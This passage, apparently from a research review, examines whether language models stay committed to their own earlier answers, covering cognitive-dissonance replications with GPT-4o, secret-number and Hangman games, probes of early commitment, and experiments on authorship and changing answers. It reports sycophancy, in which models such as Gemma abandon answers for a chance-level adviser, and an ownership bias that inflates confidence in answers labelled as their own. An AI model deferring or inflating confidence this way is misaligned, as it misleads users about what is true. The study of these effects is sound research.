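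Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, so their letter does not test the effect of free choice. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated the model as human. They maintain that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and present new data that, they say, invalidate the letter's evidence.

A fuller test would keep the essay's wording the same and vary who wrote it and whether the author had a choice. If only the tone of the text matters, neither change should make a difference. If the model is committed to its own words, free choice should matter for its own essay and hardly at all for someone else's. But the simulator reading predicts the same pattern, as it does for any change of speaker, so the test could refute only the simplest version of the text reading.

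In an interview with Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, Lehr said it was still an open question how consistently the effect would replicate, whether other models would show it and what mechanism produces it. The Harvard article mentions replications with essays on Xi and El-Sisi, which cover more leaders but not more models.

### Favouring the chosen option

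*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, AAAI 2025) provides evidence from more models. It tests them for choice-supportive bias, which in people is the tendency to remember the things they chose as better than they were and the things they rejected as worse.

In one experiment, 17 models were given five pairs of options. Each option had ten features, such as "very comfortable seats" or an unidentified rattling sound. The model picked one option from each pair and then had to say which feature belonged to which option. The full list was still in the context, so a perfect score was possible. Most models still matched good features more accurately to the options they had picked than to the ones they had rejected.

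However, OpenAI's GPT models also tended to assign the bad features to the chosen option, so they may just have linked any feature more strongly to whatever they had picked. Larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones from the same family, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

In another task, which didn't depend on recall, a model read descriptions of two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits, and chose one. It then explained the neutral traits, and GPT-4o scored the explanations from −5 (hostile) to 5 (favourable). The researchers ran this 50 times with each of 19 models. Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral traits favourably or neutrally, and all of them leaned negative when describing the rejected candidate's. The researchers gave the same task to 284 university-educated people, and some of the models showed less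 bias than the people did.

Adding just the words "to you" to the prompt could change the bias greatly, and the bias grew when the prompt suggested that the model controlled the decision. This resembles the effect of free choice in the Putin study, but with a different task and many more models. It is the strongest evidence for commitment here, though the words that suggest control are again part of the text, so a model that only continues the text could also respond to them.

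A warm description of the chosen candidate may also reflect a preference the model already had. To rule that out, researchers would need ratings from before the choice, or an inserted choice that the model would not normally make. It is also unclear whether the model that explained the traits was the one that had chosen. Zhuang and colleagues describe a separate evaluating agent that receives the decision, but elsewhere they say the deciding agent explains the traits. If a separate agent produced the explanations, the bias doesn't depend on the choice being the model's own.

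Models may also simply favour themselves, which would give them some reason to favour their own answers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports massive self-preference across five studies and about 20,000 queries. But a model could favour itself without holding to its earlier answers. It is more relevant whether a model becomes surer of an answer just from seeing that it gave that answer, and researchers can test this by attributing the same answer to a different author.

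### Dissonance or self-perception

Whether the Putin result counts as commitment depends partly on why people show the same pattern. The best-known explanation is the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs and reduce it by changing one or the other. A smoker who learns of the health risks may question the evidence instead of quitting.

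In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a long, dull task that included turning pegs on a board. They paid each participant either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. On Festinger's account, $20 is a good enough reason for a small lie but $1 isn't, so the people paid $1 reduced their discomfort by deciding that they had quite liked the task.

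Daryl Bem offered another explanation, self-perception theory, in 1967. He argued that people often don't know their own attitudes directly and infer them from what they do, much as an onlooker would. An onlooker would conclude that someone who praised a dull task for $1 probably liked it, but could tell little if the payment was $20. Bem's explanation doesn't involve discomfort. He described the peg experiment to outsiders and asked them how much a participant had enjoyed the task, and their estimates followed the same pattern as the participants' ratings.

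A language model reading its own transcript is in much the same position as Bem's outsiders, with only the text to go on. In the Putin study, the free-choice request corresponds to the $1 payment, and the order corresponds to the $20 payment.

Researchers can't simply assume that a model feels discomfort, but the ratings alone can't rule out Festinger's explanation. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulated participants in several classic experiments, including the peg task (with payments of $5 and $200). Some followed a decision rule based on Festinger's theory, and some followed one based on Bem's. Others followed Elliot Aronson's version of Festinger's theory, in which dissonance comes from acting against one's idea of oneself. The researchers adjusted each kind until it reproduced the effects known from people. After so much adjustment, the match is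 little evidence of which theory is right, but it does suggest that quite different processes can produce the same ratings.

Psychologists came to accept that self-perception theory and dissonance theory cover different cases. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, a paper on how avatars change their users' behaviour, self-perception fits people with vague attitudes, and dissonance fits a clear conflict between belief and action. GPT-4o's view of Putin's overall leadership looks like a case for self-perception, because its average rating in the first pilot, after an essay on the normal distribution, was just under 4, and 4 is labelled "neither good nor bad" on the scale.

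The model had a more definite view of Putin's leadership style, rating it 2.5 to 2.9 in the third pilot, where 3 means slightly bad. A favourable essay still raised that rating to more than 5. If dissonance explained the change, this conflict between the model's view and the essay should have produced a clear effect of free choice, but the effect was inconclusive. ChatGPT's memory feature was also still on and had stored notes in one control group but not the other, so the pilot is at most weak evidence against the dissonance explanation.

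If Bem is right about people, then some of what looks like standing by one's word is people inferring what they think from what they have said. If we call this commitment in a person, it would be odd not to call it commitment in a model that makes the same inference. Being committed to an answer and continuing the text then come much closer, because the earlier answers that serve as evidence are the model's own. Such a model could meet two of the working criteria, because it would give more weight to its own answers than to a stranger's, and more weight to answers it gave freely than to those it was told to give.

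On Bem's account, however, a model would have no particular reason to defend an answer. Suppose a woman infers from having praised the peg task for a dollar that she liked it, and then finds a note she wrote that afternoon saying she was bored. The note is better evidence, so she changes her mind. A person trying to reduce dissonance might look for a way to explain the note away.

The Putin study is only a weak test of whether the model is committed to its answers. The researchers told GPT-4o to set its essay aside and give its true perceptions, and the essay influenced the ratings anyway. But when Cummins and colleagues used the same prompts with essays supplied by the user, those essays also influenced the ratings. So the essay's influence doesn't show that the model was committed to what it had written.

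A better test would be to show the model, after the essay, the ratings it gave Putin in 50 fresh conversations without one. If the model is only inferring its opinion from its past words, those ratings are far better evidence than one essay written on request, and its rating should move back toward them. If it is committed in the stronger sense, its rating should move back less after its own essay than after the same essay by someone else.

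## Was anything chosen before the answer was written?

When a person calls chess a sport and later defends the claim, we usually assume that she held the view before she spoke, so she can be committed to the view as well as to her words. A language model that answers Yes to the same question may have held no such view. With a different random draw, it might have answered No and defended that just as firmly. If it had no prior view, any later commitment would be only to the words in the context, much as the simulator reading holds. If it had settled on Yes before writing the word, it could also be committed to that earlier choice.

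Games with a secret are a convenient test because the player is supposed to choose the secret several turns before revealing it. In twenty questions, a person who plays fair thinks of an object and answers every question about it. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chat assistant playing the game has no object in mind and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. A user can check this by giving up, asking for the object and then regenerating the reply. Sometimes the model names a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

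### The secret number

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, ran this game between two models. One saw ten numbers between 0 and 99, each labelled with an index from 0 to 9, and had to choose one secretly. The other tried to find it with yes/no questions. After every turn, the researchers asked the first model for the index of its secret number in a copy of the conversation, so the question never appeared in the game itself. In a second version, the ten options were named things, such as animals.

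In the number game, the reported index changed on 43% of turns for GPT-4o, 38% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 17% for Seed-1.6 and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rates were lower with named things, though only slightly for DeepSeek. Luo and colleagues removed the randomness from the models' word choice wherever the provider allowed it, so chance explains little of the drift. They conclude that models fail to hold on to an internal goal. To address this, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its later reports close to its first one, which cut the drift from 37% to 14%. But their automated judge still found contradictions in every game, so the training made the reports more stable without making the answers consistent with them.

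Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the models may never have had a goal to lose. A model can hardly lie about a number it never picked. The question "which did you choose?" becomes part of the context, so the reply shows only what the model favours after reading it. He calls the researcher's mistake of treating such a reply as evidence of an earlier choice "deferred commitment". The same caution applies to a model's later explanations of a choice, and to asking it whether it intended an earlier output.

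His own experiment used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each received ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only with DONE. The experimenter's software then inserted DONE as the model's reply. The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model's internal state was too, yet its answers ranged over the ten options.

He then told the model in the system prompt that its secret choice was index 8. The models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When he asked for the number itself instead of its index, both models got it right in all 160 cases. Repeated questions produced essentially no drift when the context contained a choice, but without one they produced drift much like that in Luo and colleagues' games.

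Shkolnikov used other conditions to test alternative explanations. In one, the system prompt mentioned an index left over from a finished game, to check whether the models were just repeating any index in the prompt. In another, the model only relayed the answers of another player who had chosen. He also reworded the question several times and tried the override instruction that Luo and colleagues had used. He reports that the rewordings, the override and the leftover index gave the same qualitative result. The experiment was preregistered, but he had to correct it twice, because he had matched records wrongly in one analysis of the override and had taken the override's wording from the wrong one of Luo and colleagues' prompts. He reran both parts and withdrew one earlier claim. The main result didn't depend on either part.

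Logic alone shows that two runs with the same transcript can't hold different secrets. The experiment also showed that the state they share didn't determine a single option. If the models had reported option 8 every time, with nothing in the context to suggest it, it would have been reasonable to say that they had chosen it.

Drift is also not necessarily a fault. Two of the five scripted questions in Shkolnikov's game narrow the options until only index 8 fits the answers. A careful reader of the transcript would change their guess as the clues came in, and a model that did the same would appear to drift.

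Luo and colleagues published six months before Shkolnikov, so they weren't responding to him, but they had already reported that models stay consistent when the target is in the context. The two studies therefore agree about the behaviour but disagree about whether there was a target that could drift. A defender of Luo and colleagues could say that the network does hold a target and that asking about index numbers is a poor way to detect it. They list the artificial indices among their limitations. Shkolnikov accepts that models can contain representations of this kind, but he thinks the evidence for one would have to come from the model's internal states rather than a later report.

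### Adding up the Yes answers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, test whether a model has picked a number without asking it to reveal the number. The user tells the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and the model's turn confirms that it has. The user then asks whether it is one particular number, and each of the ten numbers is tested this way in 200 separate conversations. Someone who has picked a number would say Yes to exactly one of the ten questions, so over many games the ten Yes rates should add up to 1.

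Seven of the 17 models answered No to every number in every trial, and most of the others also fell well short of 1. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how likely a guess is to be right, and a single guess among ten numbers is usually wrong.

A player who had picked a number would have a total of 1 on every range. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close on the range 1 to 10, with a total of 1.085. It said Yes to 7 in about 60% of trials and to 6 in 20%, much as a group of people who favor 7 might. But its total was 2.18 on the range 1 to 3 and 0.08 on 1 to 20, so the result for 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have better totals, but they still couldn't hold a different secret number in each run unless they wrote it somewhere.

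### Writing the secret down

Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that this shortcoming is easy to fix by having the model record its object in a monologue the user doesn't see. Models that write out hidden reasoning can now do that.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model without such a record cannot play Hangman properly. Suppose the player has found that a four-letter word ends in "zz", so that "jazz" and "fuzz" both fit, and then guesses the letter A. The host must say Yes if the chosen word was "jazz" and No if it was "fuzz". The model sees the same text in both cases, so it gives the same probabilities in both, and they can't be right for both words.

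The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. It doesn't exclude a model that plays "jazz" in every game, because such a model can answer as if the word were "jazz" using only the public text. That model would be perfectly consistent, and its choice would exist before the game began. The proof therefore excludes only secrets that can differ from one run to the next, as does Shkolnikov's argument.

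Baldelli and colleagues also tested four open-weight reasoning models as Hangman hosts. After four turns they made copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its word. In the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, using five candidates that fitted the letters so far, including the word the model had revealed. A model passed a game if it said Yes to its own word and No to the other four. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

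| Model | Earlier reasoning deleted | All earlier reasoning kept | Short private notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 |

The results were less consistent on a second task, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. Keeping the reasoning raised Qwen3 235B's score from 14% to 82%, but Qwen3 32B's only from 12% to 16%. Qwen3 32B also tended to reveal the illness in conversation.

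Reasoning helps only if it is still in the context on the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues found the Hangman failure in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well, and attribute it to chat interfaces that discarded the reasoning between turns. If developers send the reasoning back with each message, as they now do for Claude, a secret word written in it could remain available.

A reasoning model can also succeed without having chosen anything early on. Huang and colleagues adapted a magic trick in which the spectator thinks of four numbers, shuffles and discards them on instruction, and finds that the last one left matches one set aside earlier. The models' replies during the trick were scripted, except for the final answer. DeepSeek-R1 got the match in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, while most models that answered without reasoning were close to zero. But a model can invent four numbers in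 its final reasoning and work through the whole routine then. DeepSeek-R1 probably did something like this, since the earlier turns contained no numbers. Its success shows that it can carry out the steps, but not whether it had four numbers in mind when the trick began.

With hidden reasoning, the model therefore chooses earlier, when it writes the secret down. After that it has a real choice to keep to, one that the user can't see. That choice is still text in the context, so the simulator reading can explain the later consistency in the same way as before.

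### Answers settled early

No number in a list of ten arbitrary numbers is the right choice. Most questions people ask a model do favour some answer, and for those there is good evidence that the model often settles on its answer before writing it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to reply in five lines, ending with its verdict. After each token, they calculated the log-odds of yes against no from the probabilities the model would give each verdict at that point. They counted the model as committed from the first token at which it gave its eventual answer at least 88% of the combined probability of yes and no, and continued to do so.

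In 96 replies to the standard version, the verdict appeared at token 43 on average, and the model had settled on it about 17 tokens earlier. The lead was 17 to 20 tokens with a reworded prompt or different words for yes and no, and 31 tokens when the task was to say which of two sums was larger. The model got 16% of those comparisons wrong. In eight of the wrong replies it had settled on the wrong answer about 19 tokens in advance, so the measure tracks what the model is going to say, whether or not it is true.

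This evidence comes from one small model doing two kinds of simple arithmetic, with the randomness turned off. The lead was shorter in a replication with cleaner templates. In a five-line reply, the earlier lines may already imply the verdict, so a settled preference could just reflect the model conditioning on its own working. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the preference causes the answer. When they altered the internal states to shift the log-odds, the written verdict did not reliably change.

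Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a tool, such as an external program. A simple classifier could identify the decision from a model's internal states with high confidence before the model produced its reply, and in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Shifting the states along the direction the classifier used reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. This is stronger evidence that a choice precedes the text, because changing the states changed the decision.

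In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a single question. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo ran the question 210 times, using five system prompts, with and without reasoning. The model answered "walk" in 194 runs and "drive" in 10, and gave no clear answer in 6. In each condition, 85% to 100% of the randomly sampled runs were wrong, even when the system prompt mentioned that the car was parked in the user's driveway.

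Reasoning rarely helped, although nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with reasoning. Jo nearly reported that it helped, because in a first attempt the reasoning runs were wrong only 45% to 95% of the time. But 31 of those runs had hit the output limit before reaching an answer, and the apparent improvement disappeared with a larger limit.

Jo also tried to detect the answer before it appeared, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Just before the answer, the oracle reported "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% on unrelated prompts. It also reported "walk" in five of the six runs that ended with "drive", so the model may have favoured "walk" and switched late. This evidence is weak because the samples are tiny and the oracle depends heavily on wording. When Jo tested it on the answer itself, it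 identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs if the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 if the question was open. Jo treats it as established that the answer is often present in the internal states before the reasoning, citing Cox and colleagues (2026), who detected it with trained classifiers.

The car-wash and secret-number results are consistent with each other. In each experiment, the model starts every run in the same state. That state strongly favours one answer to the car-wash question, so reruns agree, but it doesn't strongly favour any of the ten options for the secret number, so reruns differ. An answer fixed this way is a standing disposition of the model, and Armstrong's tests suggest that such answers are common.

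### Fixed in advance or binding afterwards

A model can choose an answer before writing it without being committed to it afterward, and the reverse is also possible. Similarly, a regular at a restaurant may order the same soup every week and still switch happily when the waiter recommends the fish. Someone who picked the restaurant by tossing a coin had no preference beforehand but may refuse to change the booking later.

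The models in the secret-number game resemble the coin-tosser. In one variant, Shkolnikov picked an option by random draw and left it in the conversation. When he asked again, the models favoured that option in about 99% of the branches. When he asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons that fitted it, although it had been drawn at random. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, the models gave that reason.

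The 99% is weaker evidence of commitment than it sounds, because the later question asks which option the model chose and the transcript contains the answer. Any attentive reader would give the same reply. In a stricter test, the earlier choice would make one answer to the later question easier without determining it, as in the pairs of questions Armstrong used to measure coupling.

A random draw can even produce an answer that the model ranks lower. Shkolnikov showed the same two models an equipment log of twenty lines and asked, for example, whether it recorded more than four entries of some kind. The sampling settings ruled out the false answer in all but 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those remaining cases, about one in five drawn answers was false. If a model went on to defend such an answer, a prior choice could not explain it, because the model was disposed to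 give the other answer. Experimenters create the same situation on purpose when they insert an answer the model would not give.

The tool-use study comes closest to testing whether an early choice binds the model before it has written any answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that when they reversed the decision inside the network, the reasoning often justified the new decision. If the early choice were binding, one would expect the reasoning to oppose the reversal. The model also reasoned for longer when they disturbed its state, and in many cases the original decision survived. This could be a sign of resistance, or the intervention may have been too weak.

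For most questions, then, it is hard to tell whether a model repeats an answer because it is committed to it or because it would have given that answer anyway. A model that answers "walk" in nearly every run will probably do so again when asked a second time, whether or not its first answer is in the context. Questions on which reruns split are more useful, because the model's disposition doesn't decide the answer. If later answers then differ according to the first one, the difference must come from the words already in the context. Those words may have more influence because the model appears to have written them itself.

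## Does it matter whose answer it was?

One way to find out is to keep an earlier answer word for word and change only who is supposed to have given it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, did this with questions about the latitude of cities. (Kumaran and colleagues later published a version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.)

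### Deciding twice

A typical question asks for the latitude of Ban Pa Sak and offers 16.8 and 25.3. The researchers made each wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the true value. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, got about three in four questions right. The researchers recorded its answers and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. These probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers used 40,000 other questions to rescale them until a confidence of 80% meant roughly an 80% chance of being right.

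They then started a second conversation with the same question at the top. In the shown condition, Gemma's turn contained its first answer. In the hidden condition, they replaced the answer's letter with "xx" and told Gemma so. In both, a new user message described another language model, trained on the same data, with a stated accuracy between 50% (no better than chance) and 100%. This adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no visible answer. Gemma then gave a final answer, which could differ from its first. The researchers invented the adviser and made up its answers to suit each condition. With two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy, Gemma saw each of 2,000 questions in 36 versions.

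The hidden condition would be impossible with people, because they remember what they said. A stateless model doesn't remember its first answer, so when that answer is hidden it has to decide afresh, and its second answer comes close to showing its standing disposition. If the two answers differ when the adviser gives no advice, the cause must be random sampling or some small effect of the new wording. The wording had little effect on Gemma, since its average confidence in its first choice hardly changed.

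GPT-4o was less steady than Gemma. With no advice and its first answer hidden, it changed its answer 35% of the time, and its confidence in its first choice fell by about 15 points. The message in this condition invites the model to change its answer, which may hint that the answer was wrong. The condition is therefore a better baseline for Gemma than for GPT-4o.

### What changed when Gemma could see its answer

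Averaged over all the versions, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. These averages combine three very different situations.

| Advice | Changed its mind, answer hidden | Changed its mind, answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| No advice | about 12% | 0% |
| Adviser agrees | almost 0% | 0% |

(The 12% follows from the overall average and the other two figures in its column.)

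The middle row is the simplest to interpret because nothing new happened between the two decisions, and the conditions differed only in whether Gemma could see its first answer. It switched about one time in eight when it couldn't see the answer and never when it could. Across all kinds of advice, its confidence in its first choice was also about 21 points higher when the answer was visible.

Someone who finds last week's answer in her notebook can reasonably become more confident in it, because she may have had a good reason that she has since forgotten. But Gemma still has the parameters and the question that led it to pick 25.3. Its first answer also depended partly on a random draw. An ideal reasoner in Gemma's position would therefore learn nothing from seeing that answer.

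Three other models behaved similarly. Showing them their first answers lowered the rate at which they changed their answers by about 17 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B, 15 for GPT-4o and 25 for OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model. A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model couldn't use the advice. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47%) than when the adviser disagreed (34%), so the researchers didn't test it further.

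Kumaran and colleagues also fitted a formula to Gemma's answers on four-option trivia questions. In it, seeing the first answer adds about 1.4 to the log-odds, enough to raise an even chance to 80%. With the same values, the formula also predicted Gemma's behaviour well on a set of maths problems, so the effect is not limited to questions about latitude.

### Copying

A simpler explanation is that Gemma copied the letter. The line "My answer is b" appears shortly before the model has to complete "My final answer is:", and language models are very good at repeating patterns in their context.

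To test this, the researchers asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question it always gets right. In one condition, they replaced its answer with the wrong one. Averaged over the kinds of advice, Gemma abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and its own answer in 8.8%. A model that simply copied would have kept both about equally often.

So Gemma did read the question again before giving its final answer. But the test is limited, because Gemma always knows which number is even. It has much less to go on when answering a latitude question, so it might rely on a visible letter there even though it ignores one when the right answer is obvious. Gemma also kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though an adviser who endorsed that answer may explain some of those cases. The experiment mostly shows that a strong existing disposition usually overrides an inserted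 answer, as it did when Claude went back to indie games.

Another possibility was that models favor text in the context over what they have to recall. The researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the relevant information was in the context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2%) than when it couldn't (33.2%). The researchers describe this effect as no different in size from the original one in their main text, but as significantly smaller in a supplementary caption.

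### The same answer from another model

In the last of these experiments, the researchers told Gemma that the original answer came from another language model of similar size, LLM 1. A second model, LLM 2, then gave advice as before. Gemma changed the original answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown, a difference that was not statistically significant. By contrast, showing the answer reduced the rate of changes by more than half when Gemma took the answer to be its own.

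This is better evidence against copying than the even-number test, because the questions were as hard as before. Judging by the published prompt, the researchers changed only the user's message, so "My answer is b" was still in the model's own turn. If Gemma had been repeating the nearest letter, it would have repeated that "b" too.

Gemma gave its own first answer a lot of weight and ignored another model's answer. This also counts against the simplest form of the view that models only continue the text, in which words have much the same influence whoever wrote them. An ideal reasoner would do the reverse, because Gemma's own first answer gave it no new information, while another model's answer is at least some evidence if that model does better than chance.

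There may be a good reason why Gemma ignored LLM 1. The message stated that LLM 1's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt contained no such warning about Gemma. The message also gave Gemma the option to change "the original answer of LLM 1", and correcting another model's answer is a different task from revising one's own. A cleaner experiment would have changed only the name. The researchers report the LLM 1 experiment, like the other controls, only for Gemma 3 12B.

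The result may also depend on how much the earlier text contains. When Cummins and colleagues gave GPT-4o essays about Putin and attributed them to the user, its ratings of him still changed. An essay contains arguments that the model can use later, whoever wrote it, while a single-letter answer contains none, so the letter's influence depends much more on who seems to have chosen it.

### Giving way to a coin-flipper

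A model committed to an answer should be harder to argue out of it. By that standard, the evidence is mixed. This table shows how often each model changed its answer after the adviser disagreed.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

For three of the models, seeing the first answer cut the effect of opposition by about half or more, but it made little difference for GPT-4o. GPT-4o kept a visible answer more than 99% of the time when the adviser was silent but dropped it five times in six when the adviser disagreed, so any commitment to that answer was usually too weak to withstand disagreement.

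Suppose a model is 80% confident in b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. An ideal reasoner would start from the model's log-odds of 1.39 and subtract 0.85 (the natural logarithm of 0.7 divided by 0.3) for the advice. The remaining 0.54 corresponds to a confidence of 63%, so the ideal reasoner would be less sure but would stay with b. With its answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as an ideal reasoner's would. In this example, that would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to a.

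When the adviser agreed, Gemma moved only 1.1 times as far as it should have, so it wasn't overreacting to advice in general. When the adviser disagreed and Gemma could see its own answer, it still moved 2.0 times as far as it should have, after the researchers adjusted for the extra confidence it gained from seeing the answer.

An ideal reasoner choosing between two options should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched far more readily than that.

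| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than chance. Gemma usually switched to such an adviser's answer even when Gemma's confidence in its own answer was 70%.

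Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have taught models to defer, which is known as sycophancy. But they point out that a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement, and Gemma did not. The simulator reading offers another explanation. People who mention that another expert disagrees, and add that you may change your answer, often think you are wrong. A text predictor could pick up that hint regardless of how accurate the expert is.

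These two tendencies partly offset each other. When Gemma 3 12B could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, it ended up about 9 points more confident than an ideal reasoner, a smaller error than either tendency produces alone. GPT-4o ended up 25 points less confident than an ideal reasoner. A study that measured only how often models back down could easily miss their attachment to their own answers when the effect of opposing advice outweighs it.

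### What a text predictor would expect

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias toward an earlier answer comes from a drive for self-consistency and doesn't arise when the answer belongs to another model. Gemma, at least, does show this difference. But Gemma could learn who wrote the answer only from the words in the prompt, and a model that predicts human writing well would also predict that speakers stand by their own words more than by a stranger's.

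So the experiment shows that authorship makes a difference, but few defenders of the simulator reading deny this. The researchers didn't test a base model, which would have shown whether the gap between own and borrowed answers exists before a model is trained as an assistant. They propose comparing models trained with and without human feedback, but their aim is to explain why models overreact to criticism.

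Two studies from June 2026 looked at authorship in newer models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used the turn markers to indicate whose answer it was. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and placed a possible answer in either the assistant turn or the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was right, and measured this in three ways: the probability the model gave to the word "true", a percentage, and a phrase between "very low" and "very high".

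Across six open-weight models, average confidence was 16, 18 and 27 points higher when the answer was in the assistant turn. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was 8, 11 and 22 points higher. Measured by percentages, the increase was under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

This study is useful because the models had not chosen most of these answers. The researchers placed all four options in the assistant turn, one at a time, so at least three of the four were not the model's first choice. The models were still more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. A model's confidence in four mutually exclusive options should total 100%. Depending on the measure, the total was between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant turn, and between 135% and 243% for answers from the user. Models gave some wrong answers near-zero confidence when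 they came from the user and up to 60% when they were in the assistant turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They explain it as the model inferring that it must have been confident in an answer because it gave it. Bem attributed a similar inference from past behaviour to people, and a model could make it without any urge to defend the answer. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with the percentage version referring to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. Since the models only rated the answers, the study can't show whether they would have stuck to them.

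In the other study, models were more likely to abandon a correct answer when told that they had written the argument for a wrong one. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, first had each of seven models write an argument for a wrong option on MMLU questions. In a new session they asked the model the question normally, kept only the cases where it answered correctly, and then presented the argument. In half of the trials they added a note that the model had produced this reasoning in an earlier session. They turned off reasoning and randomness throughout.

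The note raised the average rate at which models gave up the correct answer from 48.7% to 55.7%, and the rate rose for all seven models.

| Model | Gave up the answer, no author named | Gave up the answer, argument credited to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |

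(The other two were Llama models, which gave way so often that the note had less room to work.)

In this experiment, the context contained the model's correct answer and an argument against it that was labeled as the model's own. The label made the argument more persuasive, though the argument should have made little difference if models simply held to whatever they had last said. This fits a model that trusts anything marked as its own. Such trust doesn't always produce consistency, because an experimenter can use it to undo an answer as well as to reinforce one.

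The note was also somewhat misleading. The models did write those arguments, but only because the researchers had instructed them to. The note said only that the model had been "asked the same question", which suggests that it had once reached the other answer by itself. A careful reader would take that as a sign that the model was unsure. The comparison was between arguments credited to the model and arguments with no named author, so it also doesn't show how persuasive an argument credited to another model would have been.

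### Separating the author from the label

All three studies told the model, in one way or another, whose text it was reading. Only Nikeghbal and colleagues also varied who had written it. In a further test, they challenged each model with ten-sentence arguments by the other models, without naming an author. Differences between the writers explained 12% of the variation in how often models gave up a correct answer, and differences between the challenged models explained 77%. Those figures don't show whether a model's own wording influences it more than other models' wording does, since some models may write better arguments. It might, because G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was surer of the next word when reading its own replies, even when they appeared in the user's turn or without turn markers. The assistant-turn marker had a separate effect that added to the first, so a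 model's own wording and its own label seem to be two different cues, at least for how sure it is of the next word.

A test of commitment would need to vary both cues and then measure how firmly the model holds its position. The replies have to be a few sentences long so that the wording can carry traces of its author, since a one-word Yes is the same text whether the model generated it or someone typed it.

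The questions should also be ones on which the model is unsure, say with a probability of Yes between 30% and 70%. If the model always answers a question the same way, its own replies all agree with its existing leaning, and any inserted reply with the opposite verdict conflicts with it. Any difference in how the model treats the two could then come from their content rather than their source. On an uncertain question, the model writes both Yes and No replies across repeated runs, so the researcher can compare a Yes that it wrote with a Yes from another source that makes the same arguments.

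Other people's replies may still be better or worse written. Two models can solve this problem if each reads both sets of replies. Call the models A and B, and let s stand for how far a reply shifts a model's log-odds on a follow-up question, compared with no earlier reply. Lower-case a and b mark replies that A and B wrote, all of them placed in the reader's own assistant turn. Then:

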